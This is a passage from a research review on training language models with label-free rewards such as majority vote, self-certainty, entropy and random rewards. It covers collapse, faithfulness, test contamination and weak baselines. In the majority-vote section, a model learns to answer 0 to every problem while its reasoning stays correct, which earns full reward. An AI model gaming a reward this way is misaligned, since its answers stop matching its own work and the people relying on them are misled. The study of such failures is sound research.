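Most of the label-free gains so far come from Qwen models trained on mathematics. Moving from competition problems to chemistry or programming is more like a natural shift than added noise, so results in other subjects are the closest available test of the pattern seen in vision. A direct test would train two copies of the same model without labels, one on familiar questions with altered wording and one on a subject that was rare in its pretraining data, and compare the gains. The studies below vary the subject or the starting model but not the wording, so they cover only half of that comparison.

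### Mathematics, science and graph puzzles

Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models on three subjects. From most to least common in pretraining text, these were mathematics, science (physics, chemistry and biology), and two kinds of computer-generated graph puzzle, Quantum Lock and Largest Island. The Qwen models were base models, and the Qwen2.5-Math versions had been pretrained on an extra trillion tokens of mathematics. The Llama models were instruction-tuned, because the base versions did not reliably follow the answer format.

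The first experiments used gold rewards but very few questions (only eight in some runs), repeated to fill each batch of 64. For each run, Rahman and colleagues located the saturation step, the first update at which the average training reward reaches 99% of its highest value. After that point the model has little left to learn from its training questions. The table shows this step and the accuracy gain up to it, in percentage points. The middle column averages two tests from the training subject.

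| Model | Training subject | Saturation step | Gain in that subject | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics | 302 | 24 | 30 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Mathematics | 55 | 10 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Science | 268 | 16 | 25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Science | 61 | 7 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Graph puzzles | 150 | 14 | 21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Graph puzzles | 29 | 6 | 9 |

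In both families, the gain within the training subject shrinks from mathematics to science to graph puzzles. This looks like the pattern in vision, but the tests differ in difficulty, and the graph runs needed larger models because the small ones never solved a puzzle.

The last column suggests that much of the gain had little to do with the subject of the training questions. Eight graph puzzles raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics by 21 points, and eight science questions raised the 1.5B model's accuracy almost as much as eight mathematics questions did. So few questions from another subject can hardly teach competition mathematics, but they can teach a model to finish its answers and state them clearly. Rahman and colleagues describe the gain as transferable reasoning. They argue that training did more than make existing successes more frequent, because pass@16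 usually rose along with single-sample accuracy. On MATH-500, however, the 1.5B Qwen2.5-Math model gained 29.7 points on a single sample and only 2.6 on pass@16. Before training, it could already solve nearly all of those questions in at least one of 16 attempts.

Rahman and colleagues attribute Llama's quick saturation to memorisation. Its training reward climbed faster than Qwen's, but its accuracy on new questions rose less, and it needed at least 512 training questions to improve much. They attribute the difference between the models to pretraining on the subject. Instruction tuning may also contribute, because it had probably already fixed many of the expression failures in the Llama models that the Qwen base models still had.

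### Training on a model's own wrong answers

In a second set of experiments, Rahman and colleagues used 2,048 questions and replaced some of the correct answers with wrong ones. For each of these replacements, they drew 96 responses to the question from the untrained model and used the most frequent wrong answer as the label. This imitates a majority vote that picks a wrong answer, except that the label stays fixed.

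With up to 30% of the labels corrupted, most models did about as well as with clean labels. Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science even with 70% of the labels corrupted. Accuracy fell for Qwen on graph puzzles and for Llama on mathematics and science once half of the labels were wrong. For Llama on mathematics, the training reward rose at almost the same rate regardless of how many labels were wrong, so the model learned its own errors about as easily as the right answers.

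Llama's difficulty seems at odds with the gradient measurements by Wilson and colleagues, who found that majority votes and gold rewards push the two Llama-Instruct models in the same direction at the start of training. But the direction shared across questions was much weaker in these models. Two gold updates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, computed from separate halves of 208 questions, had a cosine similarity of 0.44, compared with 0.80 for the base model Qwen2.5-7B with only 151 questions. When the shared direction is weak, errors on individual questions can matter more, especially if the same questions are repeated many times.

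Finally, Rahman and colleagues trained on 1,024 questions without any correct answers, using either majority vote or self-certainty as the reward. With majority vote, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved, on both mathematics and science. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting, and for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics this happened after about 200 updates. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct lost accuracy on mathematics under both rewards, even as the rewards increased.

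When trained on majority votes, Qwen2.5-3B improved on science for a while, then collapsed after about 500 updates. By update 846, roughly 53 passes through the questions, its final answer to every problem was 0. Rahman and colleagues print two of its responses. In one, the model is asked how to prepare a sucrose solution of a given strength with 100 grams of water. It correctly calculates 0.2 moles × 342 grams per mole = 68.4 grams, then answers 0. In the other, it derives the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answers 0. Both responses earned the full reward of 1 because every response to each question ended in 0.

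The model that collapsed in Self-Rewarded Training surrounded its fixed answer with unrelated words, but here the reasoning stayed sound. The vote counted only final answers, so it did not discourage the model from giving an answer that didn't match its reasoning. Training had in effect created an expression failure, since a reader could find the right answer in the reasoning of both responses.

### Faithful reasoning and the rescue of Llama

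Rahman and colleagues looked for a property of the starting model that predicts whether this kind of training will work. Their first candidate was diversity, since a model that always solves a problem the same way has little to explore. They had GPT-4o sort 16 responses to a question into K groups by solution strategy and computed

diversity = (e^H − 1) / (K − 1)

where H is the entropy of the group shares. If the groups contain half, a quarter and a quarter of the responses, H is 1.04 and the score is 0.91. Llama kept a higher score than Qwen throughout training on mathematics while generalising worse, so diversity alone did not predict success. The measure is also crude, because two equal groups score 1, exactly as sixteen different strategies do.

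The models did differ in faithfulness on mathematics, meaning whether the written reasoning supports the final answer, right or wrong. OpenAI's o3 graded each response as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned, and the sucrose response would presumably count as misaligned. A smaller share of Llama's correct answers followed from its reasoning, which fits the idea that it had memorised them.

The study's abstract presents faithfulness as the property that predicts success, but the results for the other subjects are less clear. On science, nearly all the models' correct responses were aligned, and on graph puzzles Llama and Qwen2.5-Math had similar shares of aligned correct responses. Only a combined measure, diversity among the faithful responses, identified the better model in all three subjects. Each measurement used eight questions, and the check of agreement between AI graders used 16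 responses.

To test whether faithfulness causes success, Rahman and colleagues altered Llama-3.2-3B before reinforcement learning. Starting from the base model, they combined two treatments:

- Continual pretraining on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, or none.
- Supervised fine-tuning on 43,500 mathematics problems, with either the full reasoning or just the written-up solution as the target.

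They then trained each version separately on eight questions, with 70% wrong labels, and with majority votes as labels. Fine-tuning on full reasoning made the correct answers more faithful and delayed saturation. Without it, no version improved substantially with few questions or majority votes. Extra pretraining strengthened the effect of this fine-tuning, and the version with both did best in all three settings. The version with extra pretraining and solution-only fine-tuning improved modestly, and only with noisy labels.

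The rescue shows that a starting model's preparation can matter more than the reward, but it relied on labels. Before the label-free stage, Rahman and colleagues trained the model on tens of thousands of reasoning examples, all with final answers checked as correct. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of faithfulness, because training on long worked solutions teaches mathematics and good answering habits too. The reference model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, showed no gain in these runs. It gained 11 points on MATH-500 from eight questions in the earlier runs, so its failure may depend partly on settings such as the response limit, which was four times longer in the rescue experiments.

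### Base models, tuned models and mixtures

Qwen and Llama differ in many ways. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, made a narrower comparison between base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model. They trained on the 7,500 questions in MATH with three confidence rewards: self-certainty, average token entropy and average log-probability. The table shows percent accuracy on MATH-500 with the self-certainty reward.

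| Starting model | Before | After 20 updates | After 80 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.2 | 63.0 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 58.3 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7 | 62.1 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 57.1 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 62.1 | 49.6 |

The instruction-tuned model lost accuracy from the start with all three rewards. Its base version gained accuracy at first, then lost more than it had gained. Only the model with extra mathematical pretraining kept improving, as in the majority-vote runs by Rahman and colleagues. The choice of reward also affected each model differently. Average entropy raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 59.1% to 78.8% over the same 80 updates but made Qwen2.5-3B collapse before update 40.

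Zhang and colleagues also sorted 496 of Qwen2.5-3B's responses to MATH-500 questions by both format and correctness, looking for the right answer even when a response did not present it in the required way. This kind of check can distinguish expression failures from competence failures.

| Updates | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
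| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

The model seemed to solve 28 more problems after 20 updates, but the total number of right answers had fallen by two. The whole gain came from formatting. By update 40, the model was getting 30 fewer problems right than at the start. (The paper gives the last total as 235, which is the number of wrong answers.)

Some of the format errors came from overlong responses. When asked for the remainder of a long polynomial divided by x² − 1, the untrained Qwen3-1.7B found the right answer, −13x + 3, after about 2,800 tokens, then kept reconsidering how to write it until it reached the 3,072-token limit. After 40 updates with the entropy reward, it gave the same answer in a short solution. After 80, its solution was equally short, but it added up the x terms wrongly and answered −5x + 3. Zhang and colleagues link both changes to words such as "but",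 "wait" and "maybe", which tend to occur where entropy is high. These words fell from 5.4% to 3.4% of Qwen3-1.7B's text over 80 updates of self-certainty training. Losing a few of them stops the model from repeatedly reconsidering how to write its answer, but losing more also removes useful checks.

To find out what makes base models improve, Zhang and colleagues blended the parameters of a base model and its instruction-tuned version:

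θ = r · θ_instruct + (1 − r) · θ_base

They then trained each blend with self-certainty. Blends with r up to 0.15 improved considerably, while the blend with r = 0.2 and the fully tuned model improved little or not at all. Average token entropy before training was 0.81 for the base model, 0.49 at r = 0.15, 0.44 at r = 0.2 and 0.38 for the tuned model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model needs high initial entropy to benefit. However, the entropies at r = 0.15 and r = 0.2 are close, and blending in the tuned model also improves formatting. High entropy could just mean that the model still has expression failures to repair.

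Vision researchers also found that the result of adaptation depends on the starting network and the test set. They can change the network while keeping the images fixed. Comparisons of language models usually change the family, size, pretraining data and tuning together, so the blending experiment is unusually informative.

### Confidence rewards on programming problems

Label-free training is harder for programming in one respect, because two correct programs can look completely different and there is no simple way to count agreement for a majority vote. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore tested only confidence rewards in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* They used the three rewards from Zhang and colleagues and added a fourth, probability disparity, which is the average gap between the probabilities of the two most probable next tokens. For next-token probabilities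 of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the gap is 0.5.

The main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which its developer had already trained on 800,000 reasoning examples. Jin and colleagues trained it on 6,753 competitive programming problems, with 16 responses per problem, and compared the results with gold rewards from running the programs on test cases. They measured accuracy on LiveCodeBench.

Confidence rewards did about as well as gold rewards for roughly the first 50 updates. Accuracy with the entropy reward peaked at 16.6% after 30 updates, while gold training reached 15.4% after 100. Accuracy then levelled off or fell with all four confidence rewards, and with self-certainty it was down to 9.3% by update 200. With a longer response limit, gold training reached 17.9% after 80 updates, and the best confidence reward reached 14.7%.

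The responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer by update 100, compared with 5,300 under gold rewards. In longer runs with 16 responses per problem, three of the rewards instead eventually produced text that filled the limit of 8,192 tokens, with entropy near zero. Confidence rewards had also failed in both ways on mathematics.

Training with probability disparity also hurt performance in mathematics. Jin and colleagues found that pass@32 on AIME 2024 fell from 76.7% to 60.0% between updates 80 and 105. With gold rewards, the accuracy of a 32-sample vote on the same questions rose from 76.7% to 80.0% over the same updates.

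They also measured how well confidence separated correct programs from incorrect ones after training. In the model trained with gold rewards, correct programs had clearly higher confidence. In the models trained with confidence rewards, confidence had risen for correct and incorrect programs alike, and the two groups overlapped more. Training with confidence rewards had therefore made confidence a weaker signal of correctness. Even a strong match between confidence and correctness before training is little evidence that the signal will still be useful 100 updates later.

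Jin and colleagues then tested whether confidence training could at least replace the early part of gold training. They took models at several points in a self-certainty run and gave each 40 updates with gold rewards. Starting from update 50, accuracy reached 15.1%, close to the 15.4% from gold training throughout. Starting from update 105, it reached only 12.0%. Beginning with confidence training may save some test cases if the switch happens before the decline, but it did not raise final accuracy. Models trained with entropy or probability disparity recovered better from late switches, reaching 14.8% and 14.2%.

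In one run, Jin and colleagues trained directly on the 279 LiveCodeBench problems, which is test-time adaptation in the strict sense. Collapse came later, with responses shortening sharply only around update 70. Accuracy still fell from 16% to 10% with self-certainty, but held at about 14% with the entropy reward. Responses also shortened with Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, though less uniformly with Qwen3-4B.

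All three studies used open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Larger commercial models have usually had extensive post-training, so they probably would not get the easy formatting gains that base models do, but these experiments do not test that.

### Random rewards

If a label-free reward raises accuracy, part of the gain may come from training itself and not from information in the reward. The simplest control for this is to train with random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Shao, Li and colleagues, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for gold rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under the same treatment, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

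Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one batch can change a token's probability. Without clipping, random rewards should cancel out, since each answer is as likely to gain as to lose. If the limit is 20% either way, random pushes balance on average within it. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, upward pushes have no effect and only downward ones remain. Once it has fallen by more than 20%, only upward ones remain. A token that started at 0.9 can never rise by 20%, because its probability would exceed 1, so clipping can correct it only upwards. Clipping therefore tends to preserve habits that already have high probability in the model. For Qwen2.5-Math, Shao and colleagues think that the relevant habit is reasoning in the style of computer code.

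This bias can only appear after the first update on a batch, because the new and old probabilities are identical until then. Rahman and colleagues used one update per batch, so clipping can't explain their results. *Checking the Checkers* also describes an objection that the bias is too small to carry a useful signal and that random rewards sometimes help non-Qwen models. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) proposes that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy.

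*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to test what a model can already do. In one experiment, the researchers trained a version of OLMo-2 on strings of random tokens, either with an instruction to solve the mathematics problem and show the reasoning or with no instruction. Rewards were decided by coin toss in both cases, but accuracy after 500 updates differed sharply between the two. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The paper's explanation is that a prompt can elicit a useful behaviour, which some random updates then strengthen, so these gains depend on abilities the model already has.

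How much of the label-free gain random rewards account for depends on the model. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, random rewards reproduced about three quarters of the gain from gold rewards, so an equal gain from a label-free reward there proves little. In Prabhudesai and colleagues' entropy-reward experiments, random rewards reproduced about a third of the gain for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For the Llama and OLMo2 models in *Spurious Rewards*, random rewards explain almost none of the gain, but label-free training has also given small gains on many Llama models.

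### Memorised tests

The test questions may also have been in the model's pretraining data. *Checking the Checkers* reports a test in which models received the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had to complete the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B for only 3.8%. A model that has memorized a problem may also have memorized its answer, and almost any training could then help it produce that answer more reliably.

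*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tests models on RandomCalculation, a set of newly made calculation problems that no model could have seen. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily only when the rewards were correct. Its training was unstable with random or incorrect rewards, and its accuracy collapsed quickly with inverted ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell below its starting accuracy when the rewards were uninformative.

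This is good evidence that memory contributes to the random-reward gains on MATH-500, but calculation problems differ from competition problems in more than their age. A model may also have memorised a problem without memorising its answer. *Exploration vs Exploitation* disputes that its own training questions overlap with those used to train Qwen2.5-Math, though it notes that the model's developers acknowledged possible contamination between MATH's training and validation sets. Contamination of the test questions is the larger concern here, and clean training questions would not rule it out.

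The confidence rewards in *No Free Lunch* gained little on AIME 2025, which Zhang and colleagues describe as unseen by all their models. The reported percentages correspond to 26 questions, and no reward added more than three correct answers at any checkpoint for the Qwen3 models or Qwen2.5-3B. Most of these runs ended at or below their starting score. AIME is also much harder than MATH-500, so the small gains could reflect difficulty as well as the absence of memorised answers. Contamination might therefore explain anywhere from a small to a large part of the label-free gains for Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500, and these experiments do little to narrow that range. Contamination can't explain gains on freshly written problems, or the smaller gains of Llama models on MATH-500.

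### Weak baselines

Gains also look larger when the starting score is too low. Rahman and colleagues cite a warning by Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) that underreported baselines may have inflated claims about reinforcement learning. Reported starting scores for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 vary widely. The TTRL study reported 32.7% for a single sampled answer before training, and Lu and colleagues reported 50.0%. Zhang and colleagues measured 53.2% with greedy decoding.

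TTRL raised this model to 73.0%, a gain of 40 points over TTRL's own baseline but 23 over Lu and colleagues' baseline. By this comparison, the choice of baseline accounts for about two fifths of the reported gain. The prompt, temperature, response limit and answer-reading program can all lower a base model's score without changing its ability. Developers' instruction-tuned versions are a stricter comparison, and several label-free results only matched them.

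These explanations overlap, so the gains attributed to each can't be added together. Suppose Qwen2.5-Math has memorised the answer to a test question but usually keeps writing after it finishes its solution. Its baseline is then too low, the test is contaminated, and a random reward may be enough to make it stop in the right place. To show that a label-free reward does more than correct such problems, an experiment needs new questions, a prompt that suits the starting model, and control runs with random and format-only rewards.
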